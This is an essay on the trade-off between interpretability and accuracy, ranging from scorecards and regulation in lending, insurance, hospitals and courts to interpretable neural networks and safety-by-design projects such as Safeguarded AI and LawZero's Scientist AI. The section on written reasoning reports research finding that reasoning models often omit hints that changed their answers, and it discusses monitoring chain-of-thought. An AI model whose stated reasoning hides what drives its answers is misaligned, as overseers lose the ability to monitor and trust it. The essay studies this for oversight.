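Many American states require insurers to file their car and home insurance rates with a regulator, and in some states the regulator must approve the rates before insurers can use them. State law generally forbids rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. To apply that standard, an official has to see how each characteristic changes the price.

The generalised linear model, a family that includes logistic regression, suits this procedure because an insurer can print it as a table of multipliers:

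premium = base rate × factor for age × factor for area × factor for driving record.

With a base rate of $600 and factors of 1.4, 1.2 and 0.9, a young driver with a clean record would pay about $907. The regulator can ask why young drivers pay 40 per cent more and demand supporting claims data. Insurers' computer systems and actuarial training were built around the same tables, so both the filing rule and existing practice protected the linear model.

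The protection has a gap, because a filed table can use the output of an opaque model as an input. An insurer might multiply the premium by 1.1 for customers in the third band of a vendor's score for driving behaviour or credit history. The table is still readable, but it doesn't show why a customer landed in that band. The vendor may have to file its model too, often under a claim of trade secrecy. The ECB anticipated the same problem in lending, and its proposed exemption would not cover a regression that forms part of a more complex AI system.

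British insurers do not need a regulator to approve their prices. In the Bank of England survey, 95 per cent of insurers used AI, the highest share of any sector, and general insurance was among the areas where firms most often rated a use as high-impact. This fits the idea that filing rules slowed the change in America, but the evidence is weak because the survey does not show which models set the premiums.

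The EU's list of high-risk AI uses covers pricing for life and health insurance but not for car insurance. A car insurer's choice of model depends more on expense and accuracy, which can favour an interpretable model. For example, the EBMs predicted the cost of car claims more accurately than XGBoost did.

### Hospitals

The 2HELPS2B score, built with RiskSLIM, suits doctors' habit of adding up a few points at the bedside. Struck and colleagues published it in 2017 to estimate which hospital patients would have seizures that only an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, would reveal. A patient gets one point for each of the following:

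- a rhythmic or repeating pattern faster than two cycles per second
- isolated discharges of the kind seen in epilepsy
- certain patterns that are confined to one side of the brain or arise separately on both
- fast or sharp activity on top of a pattern
- an earlier seizure

Brief bursts of rhythmic activity add two points. The risk follows from the same logistic formula as other RiskSLIM scores:

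risk = 1 / (1 + exp(3 − score)).

A score of 0 means a risk of about 5 per cent, 1 means 12 per cent and 3 means 50 per cent. Continuous EEG monitoring is expensive and hospitals have too few machines, so doctors can use the score to stop monitoring low-risk patients early. Rudin and her collaborators reported that monitoring time per patient fell by more than 60 per cent, and estimated savings of about $6 million in the 2018 financial year. These are the developers' own estimates, not results from a randomised trial.

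Although no law required a readable model here, the score stayed in use because it took almost no effort to use, relied on findings that neurologists already recorded, and needed no new software. Its name also lists the items, which makes it easy to remember.

An opaque model can also have an advantage if it fits into existing work. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, included a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in software that hospitals already used, and hundreds of them adopted it. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the system on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents. At the alert level they studied, the system missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis, and only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had the condition.

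The Epic model was a penalised logistic regression. Like COMPAS, it was a black box because it was secret, not because it was complex, so its failure is not evidence against complex models. The case shows that hospitals will install a model they cannot inspect if it comes built into their record system, and that a simple mathematical form gives no protection when the owner keeps the weights private. Epic later revised the system and recommended training it on each hospital's own data.

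Medical imaging had no established interpretable models to protect. By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had listed more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, about three quarters of them for radiology, and many of the newer ones use deep learning. The agency reviews evidence of safety and performance but does not require that doctors be able to follow the model's calculation.

### Courts

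The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) helps American judges decide whom to release before trial. It uses nine facts about a person's age, current charge and criminal history to estimate the risks that they will miss a court date, be arrested again or be arrested for a violent crime. The Arnold foundation paid for the PSA's development and published its factors and points.

The score for missed court dates adds one point for a pending charge, one for any earlier conviction, and one for a missed hearing more than two years ago. It adds two points for a single missed hearing in the past two years, or four for two or more. A defendant with a pending charge, an earlier conviction and one missed hearing in the past two years therefore scores four out of a possible seven. A defence lawyer can check that total against the court file in a few minutes.

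Low running cost was a large part of the PSA's appeal. Court staff can complete it from existing records without interviewing the defendant, and jurisdictions pay no licence fee. New Jersey made it part of a statewide bail reform in 2017. Philanthropic money also solved the problem Rudin identified, that a model simple enough to copy is hard to sell.

Proprietary tools stayed in use even though interpretable ones were published and inexpensive. COMPAS covers more than pretrial release, so courts that already used it had reasons to keep it. The law did not force them to drop it either. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a man sentenced in Wisconsin argued that he could not challenge his COMPAS score because the method behind it was secret. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consider such scores as long as they received written warnings about the tool's limits and did not let the score decide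 the sentence.

In 2019 Idaho required pretrial risk tools to be open to inspection and barred their makers from using trade secrecy to withhold information from a defendant. That rule excludes secret models, but a published neural network could satisfy much of it. A readable tool can still face other objections. In 2020 California's voters rejected a law that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessments, after opponents argued that such tools reproduce racial bias in arrest records.

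### Why a right to an explanation does not require a readable model

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. A recital also mentions a right to an explanation, but recitals help courts interpret the law and create no duties of their own. Neither text restricts the kind of model a company may use.

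The EU's highest court explained the duty in a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the assessment had used her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but the court did not require disclosure of the algorithm. Telling her how different personal data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

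A company can do that with a black box by running it again with one input changed. If the model rejects an applicant who earns €1,800 a month but accepts the same applicant at €2,100, the statement "you would have passed with €2,100" is exactly true of the model. But the statement covers only that change, so the applicant cannot tell from it whether the rest of the model is sensible.

Rudin objects that the GDPR does not make clear whether an explanation must be complete or faithful to the model. The 2025 judgment partly resolves this by requiring the explanation to describe the procedure the company actually applied. Companies can still build a black box first and work out how to describe it later.

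### Rudin's two proposals

Rudin therefore suggested regulating the choice of model. Her stronger proposal would bar organisations from using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model with the same performance exists. She expected this to rule out proprietary models that predict re-arrest and possibly some credit scores. She also warned that applying the ban too broadly could discourage companies from building useful products.

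Such a ban depends on what counts as the same performance. With a margin of 0.005 in AUC, it would rule out CatBoost for heart attacks, because the EBM falls within that margin. It would still allow foundation models on many small tabular datasets, where their lead is larger. A regulator would also have to decide who must look for the readable model, how long they must search, and whether an EBM with fifty curves is readable enough.

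Her weaker proposal would let organisations sell black boxes but require them to report how accurately interpretable methods perform on the same problem. A court or hospital could then judge whether any gain in accuracy was worth the loss of readability. This rule would cost much less to enforce, and under it, buyers of COMPAS would have seen its accuracy compared with that of a short rule list.

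However, the seller would have a reason to choose a weak comparison. On the FICO data, a seller of XGBoost could compare it only with a CART tree and claim a clear trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Including the two-layer additive model would reverse that conclusion. The rule would work better if an independent body chose the interpretable methods, or if rivals could submit their own models to be tested on hidden data.

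None of the credit, insurance or data-protection rules described here adopts either proposal. The closest is the Federal Reserve's suggestion that banks compare a model with others during validation, but this is optional and the other models need not be readable. The ECB's request would instead make a readable model cheaper to operate than a black box. A lender could still choose the black box, but its extra accuracy would have to be worth more than the additional compliance work costs.

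## Can interpretability be built into image and language models, and at what cost?

Banks kept using scorecards partly because doing so sacrificed little accuracy. But rule lists and additive models cannot match the accuracy of neural networks on photographs and text, so researchers who want interpretable models of such data keep a neural network and constrain part of it. How much accuracy this sacrifices depends largely on how much of the network they leave unconstrained.

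### Images

ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2019), classifies a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of its training pictures. Rudin was one of its designers. To recognise birds, it works in four steps:

1. An ordinary image network divides the photograph into a grid of patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers.
2. The model holds ten prototypes for each of 200 species. Each prototype is a patch from a real training photograph, such as the head of one particular woodpecker.
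3. For each prototype, the model finds the closest patch in the new photograph and computes their similarity, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where d is the distance between their lists of numbers and ε is a small constant.
4. It multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds the results to get a score for each species.

With ε at 0.0001, an exact match has a similarity of 9.2, while a patch at a distance of 1 has 0.7. Suppose the new bird's head matches the woodpecker's with a similarity of 5 and its wing with a similarity of 3, and both weights are 1.1. The two matches add 8.8 points to the woodpecker's score. A user can look at the matched patches and check the sum, but can't see why the network scored them as similar. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that compression artefacts, which people barely notice, could change the similarity scores.

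*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) makes the intermediate step easier to name. One network predicts concepts that people have chosen, such as wing colour and beak shape, and a second model predicts the species from those concepts alone. Training reduces

error on the label + λ × error on the concepts,

so a larger λ makes the model keep more closely to the human definitions. The builder needs training pictures with the concepts already labelled, which can take a lot of expert time. In return, a user can correct a concept and see the prediction change. On knee X-rays, where the task was to grade arthritis from ten clinical concepts, correcting just two of them cut the typical error from over 0.4 grades to about 0.3.

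*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Das and colleagues, 2023) avoids the need for concept labels. A language model suggests the concepts, and a network that links pictures to text detects them. This made a bottleneck possible on ImageNet, the image collection used to train AlexNet. The table compares the accuracy of all three approaches with that of similar unconstrained networks.

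| Constrained model | Task | With constraint | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet built on VGG-19 | 200 bird species | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ProtoPNet built on ResNet-34 | 200 bird species | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| Concept bottleneck, both parts trained together | 200 bird species | 80.1% | 82.5% |
| Concept bottleneck, parts trained separately | 200 bird species | 76.0% | 82.5% |
| Label-free concept bottleneck | 1,000 ImageNet categories | 72.0% | 76.1% |

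ProtoPNet improved on the older VGG-19 network, but in the other four comparisons the interpretability constraint lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points. The ResNet-34 model's error rate rose from 17.7 to 20.8 per cent, so it made about 18 per cent more mistakes.

The two bird bottlenecks in the table differ only in how strictly the builders enforced the concepts. When both parts train together, the first network's concept scores can carry extra information, which researchers call leakage. For example, a wing-colour score of 0.83 instead of 0.81 might help identify the species for reasons unrelated to colour. Leakage probably explains some of the accuracy that joint training recovered, and it makes the concept names less trustworthy. But bottlenecks don't always reduce accuracy. On the knee X-rays, both kinds predicted slightly better than the unconstrained network.

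Mirai is a neural network that predicts a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from her mammograms. Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), a team that included Rudin, built a more interpretable version called AsymMirai. It uses Mirai's early layers to describe each image, then compares the left breast with the right and bases its risk estimate on where they differ most. A radiologist can see where the difference is and judge whether it looks suspicious.

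On 210,067 mammograms from 81,824 patients, the interpretable model AsymMirai had an AUC of 0.79 for cancer within one year, compared with 0.84 for Mirai. For cancer within five years, the figures were 0.66 and 0.71. In every hundred pairs of one cancer case and one non-cancer case, AsymMirai ranked about five fewer correctly. This gap is about ten times as large as on noisy tabular data, where a good additive model usually comes within 0.005 of the best black box. The one-year estimates are uncertain, with intervals of 0.73 to 0.85 for AsymMirai and 0.79 to 0.89 for Mirai. Despite the lower accuracy, a radiologist can check only AsymMirai's last step, because the model depends on Mirai's opaque early layers.

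The comparison showed that a simple difference between the left and right breasts accounts for much of what Mirai, the black box, can predict. AsymMirai did best on 183 patients for whom it had highlighted the same tissue over time, with a three-year AUC of 0.92. A doctor might reasonably rely on it more in such cases, although the group is small.

### Language models with most connections removed

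Language models are harder to constrain because nobody can list in advance everything they need to know. One option is to restrict the network's connections and let it learn its own concepts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. A weight is the strength of one connection, so a weight of zero removes that connection. In an ordinary "dense" model, nearly every part affects nearly every other.

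The procedure starts with a dense network and gradually removes more connections. After each training step, it keeps the largest weights in each part of the network and sets the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remains nonzero. Gao and colleagues then looked for the smallest circuit, or group of connected parts, that could do a given task. They froze as many parts as possible at their average activity while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86 per cent for the right answer.

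The researchers used 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has appeared. A second neuron's output is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head, a component that copies information between positions in the text, uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to choose the closing one. Across the tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss.

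Reading a circuit can also reveal a fault. One model decides whether to close one or two square brackets by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Two opening brackets among ten symbols give an average of 0.2, but among forty they give only 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Doctors got the same kind of benefit from seeing the asthma term in the pneumonia model, but here the inputs were raw text.

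The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as a dense model of the same ability, both to train and to run. Matching a dense model that cost $1 million to train would therefore cost $100 million to $1 billion. Graphics processors handle full tables of numbers well but gain little from zeros scattered among them. Better software could reduce the extra computing, but Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. They hope for a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020.

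Interpreting the circuits also takes human effort. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of three circuits, which they had picked because they looked simple. They could not yet scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, a far larger share than in dense models. That strengthens the case that sparsity makes a network easier to interpret, but it doesn't reduce the computation required.

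Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, propose changing the hardware instead, to machines whose parts can exchange only a little information. Such machines would push designers towards models that keep each computation in one place. There is no working system to measure. They write that it would be naive to expect the industry to give up performance for interpretability alone, so they hope the machines would also save energy.

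### Steerling-8B

The start-up Guide Labs constrained a much larger language model, with eight billion parameters, but only near its output. According to the company's announcement, *Steerling-8B* (February 2026), the model's predictions pass through about 33,000 named concepts, about 100,000 concepts that it discovers during training, and a residual for whatever those concepts don't capture. The model writes by filling in blanks within a block of text instead of always adding the next word.

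A concept bottleneck needs labelled examples, and none existed for a trillion words of text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company made them for Steerling. A language model attached short tags to 44 million passages. The team grouped the tags into concepts such as "Mediterranean cuisine" and trained another model to label the rest of the training text. Steerling then learned to predict the concepts and the missing words together.

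The final step is a sum, much as in an additive model:

score of a word = contributions of named concepts + contributions of discovered concepts + residual.

Suppose that the human-named concept "Mediterranean cuisine" adds 2.0 to the score for "olive", a discovered concept adds 1.5 and the residual adds 0.5. Concepts then account for 3.5 of the 4.0 total, or about 88 per cent, which matches Steerling's average before instruction training. The published share counts both kinds of concept. In this example, "Mediterranean cuisine" accounts for only half of the score, and people still have to work out what discovered concepts mean.

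The sum also covers only the end of the computation. An ordinary transformer determines which concepts are active, and it remains as opaque as the network that chooses similar patients in the hybrid methods for tables. A forum comment on *Steerling-8B* questioned whether the labelled concepts really cause the model's decisions. They do in a narrow sense, since their contributions enter the score directly. The more serious problem is leakage, where a concept carries information beyond its label. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen and trained the model to limit it.

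The table compares Steerling with ordinary open models of similar size, all before training to follow instructions. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25 per cent, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. The average covers seven tests. The compute figures come from a shorter account of the work, Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026).

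| Model | Released | Training compute | MMLU | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | February 2026 | 1× | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | July 2023 | about 2× | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | November 2023 | about 2× | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | February 2024 | about 5× | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | about 16× | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | November 2024 | about 4× | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
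| LLaDA 8B | February 2025 | about 2× | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |

Steerling's average score falls between those of DeepSeek 7B and Gemma 1 7B, which puts it about two years behind open models of its size. Guide Labs describes it as within about 10 per cent of its peers on average and ahead of models with comparable training budgets. The first claim is roughly right, since the six other models average 57.8. The second is true of Llama 2 and DeepSeek but not of LLaDA, which used a similar amount of computing and scored ten points higher. LLaDA is also the closest comparison in the table because, like Steerling, it writes by filling in blanks. After both models were trained to follow instructions, the gap grew to 21 points on a different set of tests, with LLaDA at 54.7 and Steerling at 33.6.

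The gap between Steerling and frontier models is much larger. Steerling's MMLU score is close to the 43.9 per cent that GPT-3, a model more than twenty times its size, scored in 2020. DeepMind's Gopher reached 60 per cent by the end of 2021, so Steerling was more than four years behind the frontier on this test when it came out. GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in March 2023, and today's best models score so close to 100 per cent that the test hardly distinguishes them.

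Most of this gap probably comes from Steerling's small size, small training budget and mistakes in training, rather than from its interpretability. Madsen and colleagues report that they blanked out too much of the text late in the main training run, which lowered the MMLU score by about a quarter from its peak, and that they included too little mathematics and code. Further training repaired much of the damage, raising MMLU from 29.8 to 46.4. A team with more practice at building such models would presumably have a smaller gap.

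To isolate the effect of the concepts, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without them on the same data. They conclude that the concepts add a small amount to the loss, and that this amount stays fixed as models get larger. The concepts' share of the parameters falls with size, from 89 per cent in a model whose main network has only 10 million parameters to 4 per cent in Steerling, and it would be under 1 per cent in a frontier model.

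That is encouraging, but the models compared were far below frontier scale. Even to predict Steerling's loss, Guide Labs had to extrapolate across a thousandfold increase in computing. The forecast was 2.61 and the actual loss was 2.72, so Steerling typically gave the right word about 10 per cent less probability than expected. The smallest models are also a poor basis for extrapolation, because the concept library is too large for them. That handicap shrinks as models grow, which makes the interpretable design appear to improve unusually fast.

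The small loss in ability also depends on the residual. Madsen and colleagues tried a smaller model without it, so that everything had to pass through concepts, but the model lost enough ability that they put the residual back. Guide Labs had earlier reported that removing the residual from the finished model had little effect on several tests. The two results concern different things, since a model can use the residual to learn even if it relies on it less later. As with the bird bottlenecks, a constraint reduces performance less when the network can bypass it.

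Users gain some control because they can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model. When Madsen and colleagues added a concept while the model was writing, another language model rated the concept's presence in the text at 1.25 out of 2 and the quality of the writing at 1.06 out of 2. The control therefore works, but not reliably enough to guarantee what the model will write. Training the model to respond this way had almost no effect on its benchmark scores.

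Other language models of this kind are smaller. Madsen and colleagues mention PRISM, a 2026 design that applies ProtoPNet's idea to text. It builds its predictions from learned prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples.

### Studying ordinary models after training

Developers can avoid all these drawbacks by training an ordinary model and studying it afterwards. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what the parts of a trained network do and how they produce its behaviour. The model loses no accuracy and needs no special training run, but the developer has to pay for the analysis, and much of the model stays unexplained.

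The main obstacle has been that many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things. One neuron in Inception v1, an early image network, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores them in overlapping combinations of neurons. Researchers try to separate the concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the original network's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list.

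*Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) surveys such methods and their limits. Sparse autoencoders reproduce the network's original activity only approximately, a weakness they share with other post-hoc explanations. A probe, a simple model that detects a piece of information inside the network, can show that the information is present but not that the network uses it. Researchers get stronger evidence by changing the activity of one part and observing the output, but this takes a lot of computation when many parts act together. Common quality scores for sparse autoencoders can also be fairly good on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

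Difficulties like these led one of the largest interpretability teams to lower its ambitions. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now chooses specific safety problems and measures whether its methods help solve them.

Weight-sparse models may offer a way to combine the two approaches. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activity. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change over to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single mark. This is an early demonstration, as both models had only four layers, but the method would let a developer keep the efficient dense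 model and use the sparse one only to study it.

Nick Cammarata, who helped discover the cat-and-car neuron at OpenAI and now works at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, made a much more optimistic claim that attracted wide attention in October 2026. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field misread its best-known evidence. The neuron was responding to a V shape that cats' faces and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). If many neurons are like this one, researchers can study a network directly, without first using a second network to untangle it.

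The most concrete evidence comes from the last layer of Inception v1, where almost no neurons were originally easy to interpret. Cammarata reports that 99 to 100 per cent of them became easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the network's design, with its size and training data unchanged. If that is right, the network became more interpretable without losing accuracy or needing more computing. Cammarata also says people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, but presents the whole argument as a working hypothesis.

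Other researchers are not persuaded. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also disputes the claim. Experts in South Africa told van Rooyen (2026), in *AI's black box may not be so black after all*, that the findings were unverified. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI nevertheless discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was especially interested in Cammarata's work.

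Cammarata's "most neurons" and Hilton's 0.01 per cent may measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. A person could know what every neuron responds to and still not know how billions of connections turn those responses into an answer, just as they could know what every column in a credit file means without knowing the lender's rule. The image result is a good reason to look again at ordinary neurons, and other teams can test it. But it does not yet let anyone follow how a frontier language model reaches a decision, which is the standard interpretable-by-design models have to meet.

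### Written reasoning

The most readable part of a current language model is the intermediate steps that many models write out before they answer. Developers adopted these steps because they improve performance on mathematics, programming and other hard problems, not because they are readable. Writing them takes extra computing, but the better performance justifies it, so developers give up nothing more to get readable text.

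This design does not guarantee that the text describes the computation behind the answer. Naseem cites evidence that models' explanations can be superficial or misleading. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Anthropic researchers (2025) added hints to test questions and examined cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent.

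Written reasoning can still be useful for oversight, since a monitor can notice that something is wrong without a complete account. In late 2025, OpenAI researchers reported in *Monitoring Monitorability* that most frontier models were fairly, though not perfectly, monitorable in this way, and that longer reasoning usually helped. But researchers from several laboratories had warned earlier that year that changes in training could make the text less informative. Developers therefore have to check the written reasoning of every new model, whereas a scorecard stays readable for as long as a bank uses it.

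## What does this record imply for safety-constrained AI?

Developers adopted written reasoning because it made their models better at hard problems. Most safety measures don't improve performance in this way. The alignment tax is the extra cost or lost performance that comes from making an AI system safe. The larger a measure's tax, the less likely a developer with competitors is to accept it.

### Two tests of competitiveness

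Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, separate two questions about a safe system. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system would be powerful enough to compete with others. Implementation competitiveness is whether it would be much harder to build, for instance because it needs more computing or data. In money terms, the two parts of the tax add up:

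tax = (Vᵤ − Vₛ) + (Cₛ − Cᵤ).

V is what the finished system is worth to its owner, C is what it costs to build, and the subscripts u and s stand for the unconstrained and safe versions. Suppose a readable credit model is worth $20,000 less to a lender than boosted trees and takes $200,000 more in expert time to build. The tax is then $220,000, almost all of it from implementation.

Readable models for tabular data were often accurate enough to use but impractical to build. On noisy yes-or-no outcomes, good additive models nearly matched the best black boxes. But optimal trees and scoring systems often needed slow searches and scarce expert time.

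EBMs came close to passing both tests, but boosted trees still became the standard. A safe system can likewise lose to a rival if buyers assume it must be worse or already know how to use the rival.

### Three attempts at safety by design

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) defines guaranteed-safe AI as a family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier uses the world model to prove that the system meets the specification or to bound the probability that it fails. For an electricity grid, the specification might require the frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz, and the verifier might prove that the daily chance of leaving that range is below one in a million. The world model need not cover everything, but the bound does not account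 for faults that the model omits. In 2026 much of this was still research. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a British research programme, writes that a direct proof for a neural network controlling a power grid may be out of reach. The programme is also looking for certificates, which are mathematical objects that are hard to find but much easier to check.

That programme, Safeguarded AI, belongs to ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, and has a budget of £59 million. In 2024 it set out to show frontier AI doing valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does. In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the development of specialised AI for this purpose and moved £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann now considers timely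 international agreement on gatekeepers "less likely", and the programme, which ends in 2027, aims instead to make society more resilient. It is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help to prove software and hardware secure, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who helped develop deep learning, founded the non-profit LawZero to build Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed Scientist AI as a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own, for use as a research assistant and as a guardrail on other AI. In September 2026, LawZero announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany, which will pay for a Berlin office and dedicated computing in Canada (LawZero, 2026; Riehl, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). The chipmaker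 NVIDIA had donated computing resources in July (LawZero, 2026). The project has published a formal argument for the design's safety, but experimental tests are still to come.

### LawZero's claim of no trade-off

In LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the organisation states that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". Rudin said much the same of accuracy and interpretability, but she had comparisons on real tables, whereas LawZero relies on a mathematical argument. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) present it in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The design works in four steps:

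1. A program rewrites each source to record who claimed what. "This drug is safe" becomes "the manufacturer said that this drug is safe". Only such things as measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts.
2. A network called the Predictor learns to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, given this fixed body of evidence. It has to explain the manufacturer's claim, for instance by the drug being safe or by the manufacturer wanting to sell it.
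3. Training never rewards the Predictor for what its answers bring about in the world.
4. Separate code, which people can audit, handles any actions. Before releasing an answer, it asks the Predictor how much the release would raise the risk of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

The fourth step measures risk in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Suppose the Predictor estimates a 0.1 per cent chance of harm if the code withholds an answer and a 1 per cent chance if the code releases it. Releasing the answer would then raise the log-odds from −6.9 to −4.6. If the limit on this increase is 1, the code withholds the answer, because the increase is 2.3.

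This fails if the Predictor underestimates the harm. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the overall risk of the harm above a set level, and they prove that

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R is defined by sorting the possible Predictors at the start of training into groups with about the same training loss. It is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

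The proof is short algebra, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a mental-health chatbot's guardrail would have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of 100 users for such harm to occur. If 1 per cent of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, a fraction of only 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ of them would make all 10,000.

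They offer this number only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. A real network's errors would probably be related. For example, a Predictor that failed to classify flattery as harmful could make the same mistake in most of those conversations. The case for a small C is that nothing in training rewards harm, so training would favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. Nobody can calculate either number in practice. Bengio and colleagues note that a search for dangerous Predictors could refute the claim that R is small but could not confirm it.

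LawZero's "no trade-off" also means only that the training that makes this Predictor accurate penalizes coordinated deception. Scientist AI could still be less capable than an unconstrained model trained on the same budget. Bengio and colleagues write that competitive performance depends on separate assumptions. Their accuracy results hold only as data and computing grow without limit, and they specify what the rewriting program must do but don't supply one. The third step also rules out reinforcement learning that rewards a system for the results of its actions, which is how developers train many agents to complete tasks. If the design has a large alignment tax, much of it may come from this restriction.

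### The hopeful reading

LawZero's argument does not draw on the history of readable models, so any lesson from that history for Scientist AI is an inference. One favourable lesson is that people can greatly overestimate how much a constraint reduces performance. Many researchers assumed that readable models must be less accurate on tabular data, but careful tests found a negligible loss on many datasets. A safety constraint could likewise reduce performance very little in a bounded domain, such as a firewall or the controls of a water system, where a short specification covers most of what people need.

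Software offers some evidence for this. Ammann recounts that in HACMS, a DARPA programme, testers attacked formally verified components on real systems, including a manned helicopter, and the components withstood the attacks. But proofs took far more effort as systems grew. Like readable models for tables, verified software performed well once built but took too much work to build. The work needed can also fall quickly. Experts used to choose the points in a scoring system by hand, until programs such as RiskSLIM automated the search. ARIA hopes that AI agents will do the same for writing proofs.

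Rules can also preserve a market for constrained systems. European capital rules helped regression survive in banks, and American filing rules did the same for linear models in insurance. Governments could similarly require verified software in power grids or an independent guardrail on powerful agents.

However, those rules mostly protected models already in use. Banks had scorecards before they had boosted trees, so the rules only had to make switching expensive. A law favouring Scientist AI would have to displace systems that millions of people already use. The Public Safety Assessment is a more encouraging precedent, because it was a new readable tool that entered American courts with the help of philanthropic money and bail reform. LawZero likewise depends on funders who don't need a profit. But once built, the assessment cost courts almost nothing to run, whereas a guardrail for frontier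 AI has to keep improving as the AI does. Google's capital spending in 2025 was several hundred times what Canada and Germany have promised LawZero.

ARIA's experience also shows how rapid progress in AI can undermine a plan for regulation. The agency says its original plan relied on the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, and that events had ruled this out. A gatekeeper offers no protection against someone who can run a similar model without one.

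### The pessimistic reading

Interpretable models matched black boxes' accuracy on many tabular datasets, but most users did not adopt them. General-purpose systems spread to thousands of tasks, partly because their developers could divide one large training cost among all of them. A safe system built for a single domain has to recover its whole cost from that domain.

In one safety programme, expected progress in general models has already removed the reason to build a specialised system. David Dalrymple, who then directed Safeguarded AI, had planned to fund a team to develop machine learning for writing and checking formal models. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because he expected many of the abilities he needed to appear soon in ordinary frontier models.

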